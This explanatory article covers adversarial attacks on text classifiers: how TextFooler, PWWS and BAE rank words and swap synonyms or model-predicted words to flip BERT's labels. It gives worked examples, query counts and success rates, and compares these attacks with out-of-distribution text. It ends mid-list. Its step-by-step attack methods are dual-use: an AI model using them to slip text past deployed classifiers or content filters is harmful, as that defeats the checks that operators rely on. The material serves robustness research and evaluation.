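# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers, and how their outputs differ from out-of-distribution text

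## What an adversarial text is, and how it is made and measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. An adversarial attack takes a text that the classifier labels correctly and alters it until the label changes, while trying to preserve its meaning for human readers. Adding one letter can be enough. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which a classifier correctly labelled negative. When "film" was changed to "films", it labelled the review positive, though a reader would still see it as negative.

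Classifiers also mislabel text that nobody has tampered with, especially out-of-distribution (OOD) text, which comes from a source unlike that of the training data. Attacks and OOD text can both lead to wrong labels, but whether the two kinds of failure have anything else in common depends on how the classifier works and what counts as an attack.

### What the classifier computes

The classifier in the film example came from BERT, a masked language model, which is a neural network trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. To turn such a network into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and continues the training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, goes through the same two stages of training.

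A review passes through the finished classifier in a few steps. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adds a marker at the start and another at the end. Each token selects a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then follow, and each of them recomputes every token's vector in the light of all the others, so that the vector for "film" comes to depend on "skip". The vector that a layer computes for a text is its hidden representation at that layer, and a common choice is to take the vector at the start marker as standing for the whole text. From the last of these the output layer calculates one number per class, z₁ to z_C, and the softmax function turns the numbers into probabilities:

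p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) uses this maximum probability to measure the classifier's confidence. With C classes, it cannot fall below 1/C, which is 0.5 for a choice between positive and negative and 0.25 for a choice among four topics.

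Suppose a classifier's output layer gives a negative review a score of 2 for negative and −1 for positive. Softmax converts these scores into a 95% probability that the review is negative. To flip the label, an attacker must find a wording that lowers the gap between the scores from 3 to below zero. Fine-tuning trains the classifier to label the training texts correctly, but it does not guarantee that two wordings with the same meaning will get similar scores.

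### The definition, and what it leaves to the constraints

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write the definition in two lines. Let F be the victim classifier, F* an ideal labeller that is always right, x the original text and x′ the altered one. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

F*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′)

C_i(x, x′) = 1 for every i from 1 to c

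In words, the classifier labels x correctly but gives x′ a different label, and x′ passes all c constraints. A constraint is a test on the pair of texts that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One widely used constraint requires a minimum similarity between the two texts, as measured by a separate sentence-encoding model.

This definition does not include F*(x′), the correct label for the altered text, and relies on the constraints to keep that label unchanged. If an attack swaps "perfect" for "dreadful" and the similarity test allows it, the classifier's new answer is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. A text that meets the formal definition therefore shows a real classifier error only if the constraints preserved the correct label. Human studies by Morris and colleagues found that two well-known attacks often violated the constraints they were supposed to meet.

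The same paper sorts constraints into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A constraint on meaning rules out "a winter's day". A constraint on grammar rules out "Shall I compares thee". A constraint on overlap with the original, usually a maximum number of character edits, rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's". The last kind requires that the text not look suspicious. It rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning and is grammatical but doesn't sound like sixteenth-century English.

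The attacker's purpose determines which of these properties the text needs. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker has to keep the grammar intact, whereas people who share an illegal PDF know that someone has altered it and do not mind. An edit that preserves meaning can still change the correct label. For example, if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

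### Why text calls for a search

Research on adversarial examples developed around images. Pixels are numbers, so an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. This changes the label without visibly changing the picture.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts as an image can, because there is no token halfway between "film" and "films". The classifier converts tokens into vectors of continuous numbers, which an attacker can change slightly, but the changed vector generally doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker then has to move to a real word nearby, which may be the original or something unrelated. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) count image methods applied naively to word vectors among the attacks that in effect permit any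 replacement. Such attacks succeed easily, but the text they produce is very likely to lose both its grammar and its meaning. Morris and colleagues also point out that two different strings of text are never quite indistinguishable. Because a reader could notice any change, the definition of an adversarial text needs explicit constraints, whereas image researchers can often rely on a limit on the size of the change.

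The attacker has to search through whole words or characters, and the space is large. If each word in a 16-word review has ten possible substitutes, it can take eleven forms, and the review has 11¹⁶, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁶, possible versions. Even if the attacker changes exactly three words, there are 560,000 candidates. Most of the ingenuity in this field goes into finding a successful version after trying a few dozen or a few hundred of them.

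### The four parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) treat every attack as a search of this kind with four parts. The goal function defines what counts as success, the transformation generates candidate changes, the constraints rule out unacceptable ones, and the search method determines which candidates to try and in what order. They built a Python library on this scheme, also called TextAttack. At publication it included 16 attacks from earlier papers, all rewritten so that researchers could run them on the same classifiers.

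Their example shows these parts in TextFooler, a 2019 attack that swaps words for synonyms. A BERT classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability, and the goal is any other label. The transformation proposes single-word replacements from a vector space where synonyms lie close together. The constraints require the new word to be close to the old one, to have the same part of speech and to keep the encoding of the whole sentence similar. The search ranks the words by their influence on the prediction and changes the most influential first. The result is "Spotless performance by the actor", which the classifier labels negative with a probability that rounds to 100%.

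An attack's goal function can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, meaning that only a particular wrong label does, such as "business" for a sports article. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes.

Five attacks from the library show how far the other parts can vary:

| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | limit on character edits | greedy, most influential word first |
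| PWWS | synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | none beyond the stopword rule | greedy, most influential word first |
| Alzantot's genetic attack | neighbours in a space of word vectors tuned for synonyms | share of words changed, distance between word vectors, a language model's fluency score | genetic algorithm |
| BAE | words that BERT predicts for the gap | similarity of sentence encodings | greedy, most influential word first |
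| HotFlip, word version | swaps chosen by gradient | similarity of word vectors, part of speech, number of words changed | beam search, which keeps several partial solutions |

The stopword rule forbids replacing very common function words such as "the", and the library applies it to all 16 attacks. Half of them use the same greedy search by word influence. Roth and colleagues use the four-part scheme in their survey because the older practice of sorting attacks by type exaggerates the differences between them. Many attacks differ from an earlier one in only one part. The scheme also exposes a weakness in how researchers have compared attacks. If a new attack has both a new search and looser constraints, its higher success rate could come from either.

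### What the attacker can see

Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the classifier's parameters and compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input in any direction would affect the error. The attacker can then roughly rank every possible word swap with one backward pass through the network.

The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can only submit texts and read the replies. Each submission is called a query. In a score-based attack (many papers say soft-label), the reply contains the class probabilities. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.80, the attacker learns that the word matters even though the label has not changed. In a hard-label attack, the reply contains only the predicted class, so the attacker cannot see even a drop from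 0.99 to 0.51, because the label stays the same. *Label Forensics* (2025) states this condition strictly for a text classifier: no parameters, gradients or confidence scores are available, only a label for each sentence submitted.

*PivotAttack* (2026) calls the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted label, the most challenging. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), attacks in this setting often need up to tens of thousands of queries, many of them nearly identical. A defender who logs queries has a fair chance of noticing this pattern. The same paper lists the transfer attack as a way around the restriction. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and sends the resulting texts to the real one.

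Attacks compared in the same table of results may have different access to the classifier. The July 2026 evaluation of *LBA* (2026), a hard-label attack for small query budgets, includes TextFooler and TextBugger among its baselines and gives those two the confidence scores they need. A hard-label attack that matches them does so with less information about the classifier's output.

Recent comparisons in this field typically use these baselines. HotFlip appeared in 2017, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and the genetic attack in 2018, PWWS and TextFooler in 2019, and BAE in 2020. They were tested on models ranging from older recurrent networks to BERT. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, still calls TextFooler and BAE standard baselines, although BERT is no longer a leading model.

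### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked, correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the accuracy that remains once every successful alteration has replaced its original. With A for the accuracy before the attack and S for the success rate, and provided the attack runs on every text the classifier had right,

after-attack accuracy = A × (1 − S)

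Yoo and colleagues, for example, report that TextFooler lowers BERT's accuracy on news items from 94.2% to about 18%. Out of 1,000 items, BERT would classify 942 correctly before the attack. TextFooler skips the other 58 because they are already misclassified. It succeeds on 81% of the 942, or 763 items, which leaves 179 correct.

After-attack accuracy and attack success rate can compare the same classifiers differently. If one classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 40% and another's falls from 80% to 40%, their after-attack accuracy is equal, but the attack success rates are 58% and 50%. The first classifier looks more fragile only because its original accuracy was higher. If a paper reports only one of these measures, readers need the original accuracy to calculate the other.

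Successful attacks are also measured by their perturbation rate, the share of a text's words that the attack changed, and their query count, the number of submissions to the classifier it needed. In a test on 1,000 short film reviews, Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic algorithm the same constraints. The greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews, changed 18.9% of the words and used 77 queries on average. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% and changed slightly fewer words, 17.2%, but used an average of 3,226 queries. Whether the higher success rate justifies the extra queries depends on whether anyone monitors how many are sent to the classifier.

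### Four datasets

Most of the experiments that compare adversarial with OOD text draw on four public datasets. Yoo and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Dataset | Texts | Task | Classes | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews | positive or negative | 2 | 161 |
| SST-2 | film reviews | positive or negative | 2 | 16 |
| Yelp Polarity | restaurant reviews | positive or negative | 2 | 152 |
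| AG News | news items | world, sports, business, science and technology | 4 | 44 |

Longer texts take more queries to attack because they have more words to rank and try. In the same authors' runs against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 91 queries for an SST-2 review, 334 for an AG News item and 558 for an IMDB review. The success rate was 96% on the very short SST-2 texts, 81% on the mid-length AG News items and 99% on the long IMDB reviews, so length alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds.

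### What counts as out-of-distribution

OOD text is natural, unaltered text from a source that differs from the training data in topic, style or length. This definition is hard to apply to some of the datasets in the table above. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews with the same two labels, but a typical IMDB review is ten times as long as a typical SST-2 review. Chiang and Lee say that either answer is defensible: SST-2 is OOD for a classifier trained on IMDB if one goes by length, but not if one goes by subject and task. By convention, they treat any other dataset as OOD, while granting that AG News is further from IMDB than SST-2 is. Others make the same choice. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats IMDB as OOD for a model trained on SST-2, and *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023)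 uses IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp in turn as the in-distribution dataset.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, say there is little consensus on a formal definition of out-of-distribution text, and propose distinguishing two kinds of shift. They divide a text's features into those that carry information about the label, such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review, and background features that do not, such as "movie" or "book". A background shift changes the background features but the old labels still apply, for example when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews. A semantic shift changes the features that carry information about the label, typically because the new texts belong to classes that were absent from training, so none of the labels available to the classifier is correct. This happens, for example, when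 a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

Some of Chiang and Lee's pairs take the OOD text from a different task, such as film reviews given to an AG News classifier. Arora and his co-authors leave such pairs out because users usually know what a system is for. Texts from another task may well be easier to spot than texts from a neighbouring domain, so the choice of pairs can affect any conclusion about how a classifier responds to OOD text.

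Their measurements on the review datasets show that being OOD is only loosely tied to being misclassified. They trained a simple detector on word counts from IMDB and SST-2 to tell the two sources apart, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random normal text above a random abnormal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) By that test, the two sets of film reviews are different distributions. Yet a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB only dropped from 95.5% accuracy on IMDB to 89.2% on SST-2. One trained on SST-2 reached 93.8% on SST-2, 92.0% on IMDB and 94.4% on Yelp.

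An adversarial example is misclassified by definition, because the search discards every attempt that fails. Out-of-distribution text is not filtered this way, and the classifier may be right nine times out of ten when the text comes from a neighbouring domain. Some of the difference in the classifier's confidence between the two kinds of text could come from this selection alone.

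## Swapping words for synonyms

Replacing a word with a synonym is the simplest way to change a text while keeping its meaning. Two papers turned this idea into a fixed attack procedure. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, and *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, named after the last four words of its title.

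Both attacks are score-based, meaning they use the class probabilities the classifier returns for each query. Both are also greedy, replacing one word at a time and never undoing a replacement. They differ in their source of synonyms and in how they choose which word to replace first.

### How TextFooler ranks the words

Most words in a review barely affect its label, so changing them would damage the text without helping the attack. TextFooler therefore starts by measuring each word's influence. It deletes each word in turn, submits the remaining text to the classifier, and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. The shortened text is often ungrammatical, but the attack uses it only for this measurement.

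Write X for the text, X∖w for the text without the word w, Y for the correct class and F_Y for the probability the classifier gives that class. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to another class Ȳ, the formula adds the rise in that class:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If deleting a word lowers this to 0.55, the label stays positive and the word scores 0.40. If the deletion lowers it to 0.40, the label flips. The positive class has lost 0.55 and the negative class has gained 0.55, so the word scores 1.10. With two classes, adding the negative class's gain always doubles the score, because one class gains exactly what the other loses. Any word whose deletion flips the label ranks above every word whose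 deletion does not.

TextFooler then drops stop words from the ranking, because replacing them would break the grammar. The list in TextAttack's version of the attack also contains "not", "no" and "never", which prevents the crudest reversals of meaning, but it does not contain "hardly". In one of ten randomly chosen attempts against BERT that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the label changed from negative, with 83.9% confidence, to positive, with 99.8% confidence.

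Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by changing the same share of each text but choosing the words at random. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% when the words were chosen at random and 11.5% when they were chosen by ranking. On AG News, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. Swapping random words for synonyms therefore does limited damage, and most of the attack's strength comes from choosing which words to replace.

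### Counter-fitted embeddings

For each word on the ranked list, TextFooler finds candidate synonyms using a word embedding, which assigns a vector to every word in a vocabulary. Ordinary embeddings are trained on large collections of text, on the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

Antonyms break that assumption. People write "an expensive restaurant" and "an inexpensive restaurant" in similar contexts, so training gives the two words similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive" as the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used embedding. An attack that took its synonyms from this list could turn a complaint about prices into praise.

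Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts a finished embedding with the help of dictionaries. It uses a distance between vectors, d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It also uses a function τ(x) = max(0, x), which ignores negative values. With v for the old vectors and v′ for the new ones, the procedure minimises the sum of three costs:

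antonym cost = Σ τ(1 − d(v′_u, v′_w)), over all listed antonym pairs

synonym cost = Σ τ(d(v′_u, v′_w)), over all listed synonym pairs

preservation cost = Σ τ(d(v′_i, v′_j) − d(v_i, v_j)), over all pairs that were close neighbours before

The antonym penalty is zero once the two vectors are at least at right angles, while the synonym penalty is zero only when they point in the same direction. The preservation penalty applies when old neighbours drift apart, so unlisted words near a listed word tend to move with it. Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The adjustment ran in under two minutes on a laptop.

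After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" no longer included antonyms and were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a test of how well an embedding's similarities match human judgements of similarity in meaning, GloVe's rank correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.58. The correlation for another embedding, Paragram-SL999, rose from 0.69 to 0.74. TextAttack uses the counter-fitted version of Paragram-SL999 for TextFooler.

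The resulting neighbours are still not always synonyms. "Afford" is no substitute for "expensive", and the new neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) criticises counter-fitting for pulling and pushing the listed pairs without regard to their positions relative to other words. Roth and colleagues point out a limitation that no adjustment of this sort removes: an embedding has a single point for each word, however many senses the word has, so the neighbours often belong to the wrong sense. Jin and colleagues give an example from their own attack, which changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of giving evidence, but not in the sense of letting someone see an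 object.

### The filters, and the choice of a word

TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours of the word and puts them through several tests.

The first is a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. Jin and colleagues give a cosine of 0.7 in their paper, but Morris and colleagues report that the attack used 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the attack's released code and some test results point to 0.5, despite the figure in the paper. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between the two word vectors and 0.5 allows 60, so the lower threshold admits noticeably looser synonyms. The published success rates were probably measured at 0.5. For comparison, Morris and colleagues put the genetic attack's threshold at 0.75, and their own stricter variant, TF-adjusted, uses 0.9.

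Next, the candidate must have the same part of speech as the original. TextAttack's version relaxes this by letting nouns and verbs replace each other. Some ungrammatical results come from words that can be either a noun or a verb. Jin and colleagues cite "A man with headphones is biking", which became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

The last test compares the text before and after the swap. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into one vector, encodes both versions, and the two vectors must be similar enough. Accounts of this threshold also differ. Yoo and colleagues describe it as a cosine above 0.5, which would allow angles up to 60 degrees. According to comments in TextAttack's code, the original program left out a division by π, so the limit in practice was half a radian, or about 29 degrees. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.88, which is much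 stricter.

Two other settings loosen the similarity test again. TextAttack compares only a window of 15 words and skips the test for shorter texts, which would exempt many of the short reviews in SST-2. It also compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, as does the algorithm printed in the TextFooler paper. Ten swaps can therefore each stay within the limit while the text ends up far from the original. This would help explain why the adversarial news items in the paper have an average similarity of only 0.57 to their originals.

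Even so, the sentence test removes some very bad candidates. In the phrase "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the test was on and with "mise" when it was off. "Expressive" became "affective" with the test and "diction" without it. Turning the test off made the attack only slightly stronger. BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 11.2% instead of 13.6%, and the attack changed 4.0% of the words instead of 6.1%.

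Once the filters have finished, TextFooler submits the text with each surviving candidate in turn and chooses as follows:

- If one or more candidates flip the label, it keeps the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops.
- If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct class most, and goes on to the next word in the ranking.
- If no candidate lowers the probability at all, it leaves the word alone and goes on.

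When the ranking runs out before the label has changed, the attack has failed on that text.

### How PWWS orders its swaps

TextFooler ranks words by their importance to the classifier before testing their synonyms, so a word can rank high even if the classifier still labels the text correctly with any of its synonyms. PWWS avoids this problem by testing synonyms before it ranks the words.

Its candidates come from WordNet. For the i-th word, let L_i be the set of synonyms, P(y | x) the probability of the correct class for the original text x, and x′_i the text with the word w_i replaced by the candidate w′. PWWS picks the candidate that causes the largest fall in the correct class:

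w*_i = the w′ in L_i that maximises P(y | x) − P(y | x′_i)

With x*_i for the text containing that best candidate, the fall is

ΔP*_i = P(y | x) − P(y | x*_i)

PWWS also measures the saliency of the original word. This is nearly the same as TextFooler's deletion score, except that the attack replaces the word with an "unknown" marker instead of removing it. If x̂_i is the text with the marker in place,

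S(x, w_i) = P(y | x) − P(y | x̂_i)

The ordering score multiplies the two quantities, after passing the saliencies of all the words through φ, the same softmax function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities:

H_i = φ(S(x))_i × ΔP*_i

PWWS sorts the words by H, makes the chosen swaps in that order, and stops as soon as the label changes. It does not revise its choices along the way. Even if the attack changes ten words, it bases their order on probabilities computed by altering one word of the original text at a time.

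If a word names a person, place or organisation, PWWS adds one more candidate replacement, the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class. For example, a city in a sports article might be replaced with one that appears only in business news. The TextAttack library omits this rule because it requires a labelled dataset, and adds a stop-word filter that the paper's algorithm lacks. Results from the library, including those of Yoo and colleagues, therefore come from a somewhat different attack under the same name.

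PWWS has no sentence-similarity test and relies on WordNet to preserve meaning. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so some don't fit the context. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the attack changed "This is a great show" to "This is a big show", and the label went from positive (59.56%) to negative (87.76%). "Big" is a synonym of "great" when the subject is size. Other swaps in the paper preserve the meaning better, such as "nuclear" to "atomic", which by itself changed the label of a report on South Korean uranium experiments from science and technology to world news.

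### One review through both attacks

The following example uses invented probabilities. A classifier labels the review "A charming film with superb acting" positive with probability 0.95. For simplicity, suppose that both attacks have the same two candidates for each content word, all of which pass TextFooler's filters, and that deleting a word has the same effect as replacing it with the "unknown" marker. Suppose also that "A" and "with" have no effect on the probability and no candidates.

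| Word | Probability of positive without the word | Fall (importance, saliency) | Best candidate, and probability with it | Fall ΔP* | Softmax weight | Score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.25 | quaint, 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.187 | 0.092 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.02 | picture, 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.149 | 0.006 |
| superb | 0.55 | 0.40 | magnificent, 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.217 | 0.011 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.07 | playing, 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.156 | 0.036 |

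TextFooler uses the third column, so its order is "superb", "charming", "acting", "film". It tries the two candidates for "superb". Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "magnificent", which lowers the probability more, to 0.90. It then tries the candidates for "charming", which are "quaint" and "cute". Suppose that, with "magnificent" in place, "quaint" gives 0.38 and "cute" gives 0.47. Both flip the label. TextFooler chooses "cute" because the sentence encoder rates that version closer to the original, although "quaint" would have produced a more confident error. The result is "A cute film with magnificent acting".

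PWWS ranks the words by the last column, which gives the order "charming", "acting", "superb", "film". "Superb", which TextFooler changed first, is third here because its synonyms hardly change the classifier's output. PWWS replaces "charming" with "quaint", which lowers the probability to 0.46 and ends the attack after one swap. The resulting text is "A quaint film with superb acting".

TextFooler made a change to "superb" that barely helped the attack, but it sent fewer queries than PWWS. It used 11: one for the original review, six for the deletions and two for each of the two words it tried to replace. PWWS used 15 before changing anything: one for the original, six for the saliencies and eight for the candidates of all four content words. The difference can become very large in a long review with dozens of synonyms per word, because PWWS tries the synonyms of every word, while TextFooler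 tries only those of the words it reaches.

In the table, the saliency of "superb" is 20 times that of "film", but its softmax weight is only about 1.5 times as large. Saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the largest weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. The ratio is usually much lower. In practice, the ordering therefore depends mostly on ΔP*, the drop in the correct class's probability caused by the best synonym, and saliency adjusts it only slightly.

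### Which ordering works better

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with two versions that replace words in a different order, one by saliency alone and the other in reading order. All three choose the most damaging synonym for each word. Against a convolutional network trained on IMDB, PWWS changed 3.81% of the words, the saliency version 14.38% and the reading-order version 15.06%. The gap was far smaller against a recurrent network on the same reviews, where they changed 3.38%, 4.68% and 4.34% respectively.

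Ranking by saliency was thus hardly better than not ranking at all. This seems to conflict with the random-order experiment on TextFooler, but the two experiments measured different things. Jin and colleagues allowed the random version to change only as many words as the ranked one. The attacks in the PWWS comparison could continue until the label changed, so a poor ordering mainly increased the number of words changed. The victim classifiers also differed, since Ren and colleagues did not test BERT.

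*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared orderings across 15 experiments. Ranking by deletion and ranking by the "unknown" marker performed about equally well. The PWWS ordering did significantly better than either but needed far more queries. A plain greedy search, which tests the available swaps again after each change, beat PWWS by 2.5% on average and used fewer queries in eight of the 15 experiments. The paper concludes that the PWWS ordering is hard to recommend, because plain greedy search works better when the attacker can make many queries and a deletion ranking works better when queries are limited.

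### TextFooler against BERT

TextFooler became a standard baseline because of results from 2019. Jin and colleagues attacked the smaller standard version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. BERT was new then, and they describe it as the state of the art.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
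| MR, film reviews of one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp, restaurant reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake News, real or fabricated articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The fall from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB corresponds to an attack success rate of 85%, and the fall from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News to one of 87%. Real and fake articles contribute unequally to the fabricated-news figure, since Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real.

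Older classifiers did worse than BERT. On IMDB, a recurrent network's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1% of the words changed, and a convolutional network's fell from 89.2% to zero with 3.5% changed. Pre-training on large amounts of text had made BERT only slightly more resistant.

The altered texts were fairly specific to the classifier they were made to fool. Of the IMDB reviews that fooled BERT, the convolutional network labelled 84.1% correctly and the recurrent network 85.1%. Jin and colleagues call this moderate transfer, though it could equally be called weak.

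They also added adversarial examples to BERT's training data, which raised its accuracy on MR under a fresh attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random starting points and found no significant change in robustness. They saw large variation between runs and suggest that the earlier gain may have come from training only one model of each kind.

### Why news needed more changes

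TextFooler had to change 22.0% of the words in a news item and only 6.1% of those in an IMDB review. Part of this gap is due to the reviews being longer. At the average lengths in the table, 22.0% of a news item is between nine and ten words, while 6.1% of an IMDB review is about 13. These counts are rough because they come from multiplying two averages, and Jin and colleagues put the IMDB figure at ten or fewer. So the attack changed a larger share of each news item but no more words.

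*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports an attack that did better on IMDB than on AG News, and offers two possible explanations. IMDB reviews are longer, and longer texts are easier to attack. AG News also has four classes, which may make its classifier harder to fool than one with two.

Length cannot fully explain the differences in the share of words changed. MR reviews are less than half as long as news items, yet TextFooler changed a smaller share of their words, 16.7%. It also changed a smaller share in MR reviews than in news items when attacking the two older classifiers. Yelp and IMDB reviews are both long and have the same two labels, but the attack changed more than twice as large a share of the words in Yelp reviews.

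The number of classes could affect how far an attack must lower the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the label changes once that probability falls below 0.5, but with four, the correct class can still lead at 0.35 if the others split the rest, so the attack may have to lower it further. In one PWWS example, replacing "publishing" with "publication" made the classifier label a business item as science and technology with a probability of 33.81%, so the probability of business must have been even lower. However, with four classes, an attack can succeed by producing any of three wrong labels instead of only one.

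The PWWS results only partly support the link between more classes and greater resistance to attack. Ren and colleagues note that the attack was less effective with more than two classes. It cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% on IMDB, but only from 90.56% to 56.72% on AG News. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten classes, the same type of network fell from 96.01% to 57.71%. The attack's success rate there was about 40%, against 37% on AG News, even though Yahoo! Answers has more classes.

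Topic may also be harder to disguise than sentiment because more words indicate it, though none of these experiments tested this. A film review often expresses its verdict in a few adjectives, which have many synonyms, while most of the nouns and names in a news item indicate its topic. Changing "striker" leaves "goal", "coach" and the names of both clubs, and club names have no synonyms. This would fit both the larger share of changed words and PWWS's need for a special rule for names. A direct test would compare classifiers on the same texts with the same number of classes, once with topic labels and once with sentiment labels.

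Results differ on whether news is harder to attack successfully than movie reviews. TextFooler's success rates on IMDB and AG News were almost the same in Jin and colleagues' run. It did clearly worse on news when Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to run it against other copies of BERT.

### The two attacks in 2025 and 2026

Both attacks are still in use. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) applied PWWS to its test samples, on the grounds that people are less likely to notice the sentences it produces. TextFooler was still a baseline in 2026. Researchers therefore still find the attacks useful for comparison, but this doesn't show that a classifier built on a language model from 2025 or 2026 would lose four fifths of its accuracy, as BERT did.

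Newer classifiers would probably give different numbers. Moving from recurrent networks to BERT raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 0.3% to 13.6%, and later models have had far more pre-training than BERT. We can only guess how much more they would improve, because the same move raised accuracy under attack on Yelp only from 2.1% to 6.6%. Testing them on old adversarial texts wouldn't settle this, since few such texts transferred from one classifier to another in 2019. Getting a current figure requires running the attacks again on the new classifier with the same thresholds, because changing from 0.7 to 0.5 could by itself shift the result.

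An attacker's access to a classifier may matter as much as the classifier's robustness. If a service returned only labels, almost every word would score zero, so neither attack could rank the words.

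## Letting a language model propose the new words

A synonym list offers the same substitutes for a word in every context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym attack may replace "poor" with "broke", which means having no money. "Terrible" would keep the meaning. PWWS has the same weakness. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of "I highly recommend it", where WordNet offers "urge" as well as "commend" for "recommend".

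The attacks BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, all from 2020, take their candidates from a masked language model instead. All three are score-based, like TextFooler and PWWS.

### Filling a blank

The attack hides one word of the text and runs the masked language model on the resulting text, x̃. The model uses the words on both sides of the gap to calculate a probability p_MLM(z | x̃) for every token z in its vocabulary, which has 30,522 tokens in BERT's case. The attack takes the K most probable tokens as its candidates, with K = 50 in BAE.

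For "The restaurant service was ___", a language model should rank words such as "slow" or "excellent" well above "broke", because people seldom write that service was broke. Roth and colleagues add that the model seldom suggests rare words, which tend to look suspicious to a reader.

The attacker runs this model separately from the victim classifier, so its predictions do not count as queries. They also carry no information about the hidden word. The model estimates which words could fill the gap, not which words mean the same as the original.

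### BAE

BAE keeps TextFooler's deletion ranking and its rule for choosing among the candidates. At each word it puts a blank into the current version of the text, earlier changes included, and collects the model's predictions. There are four variants:

- BAE-R replaces the word.
- BAE-I keeps the word and inserts a new one to its left or right.
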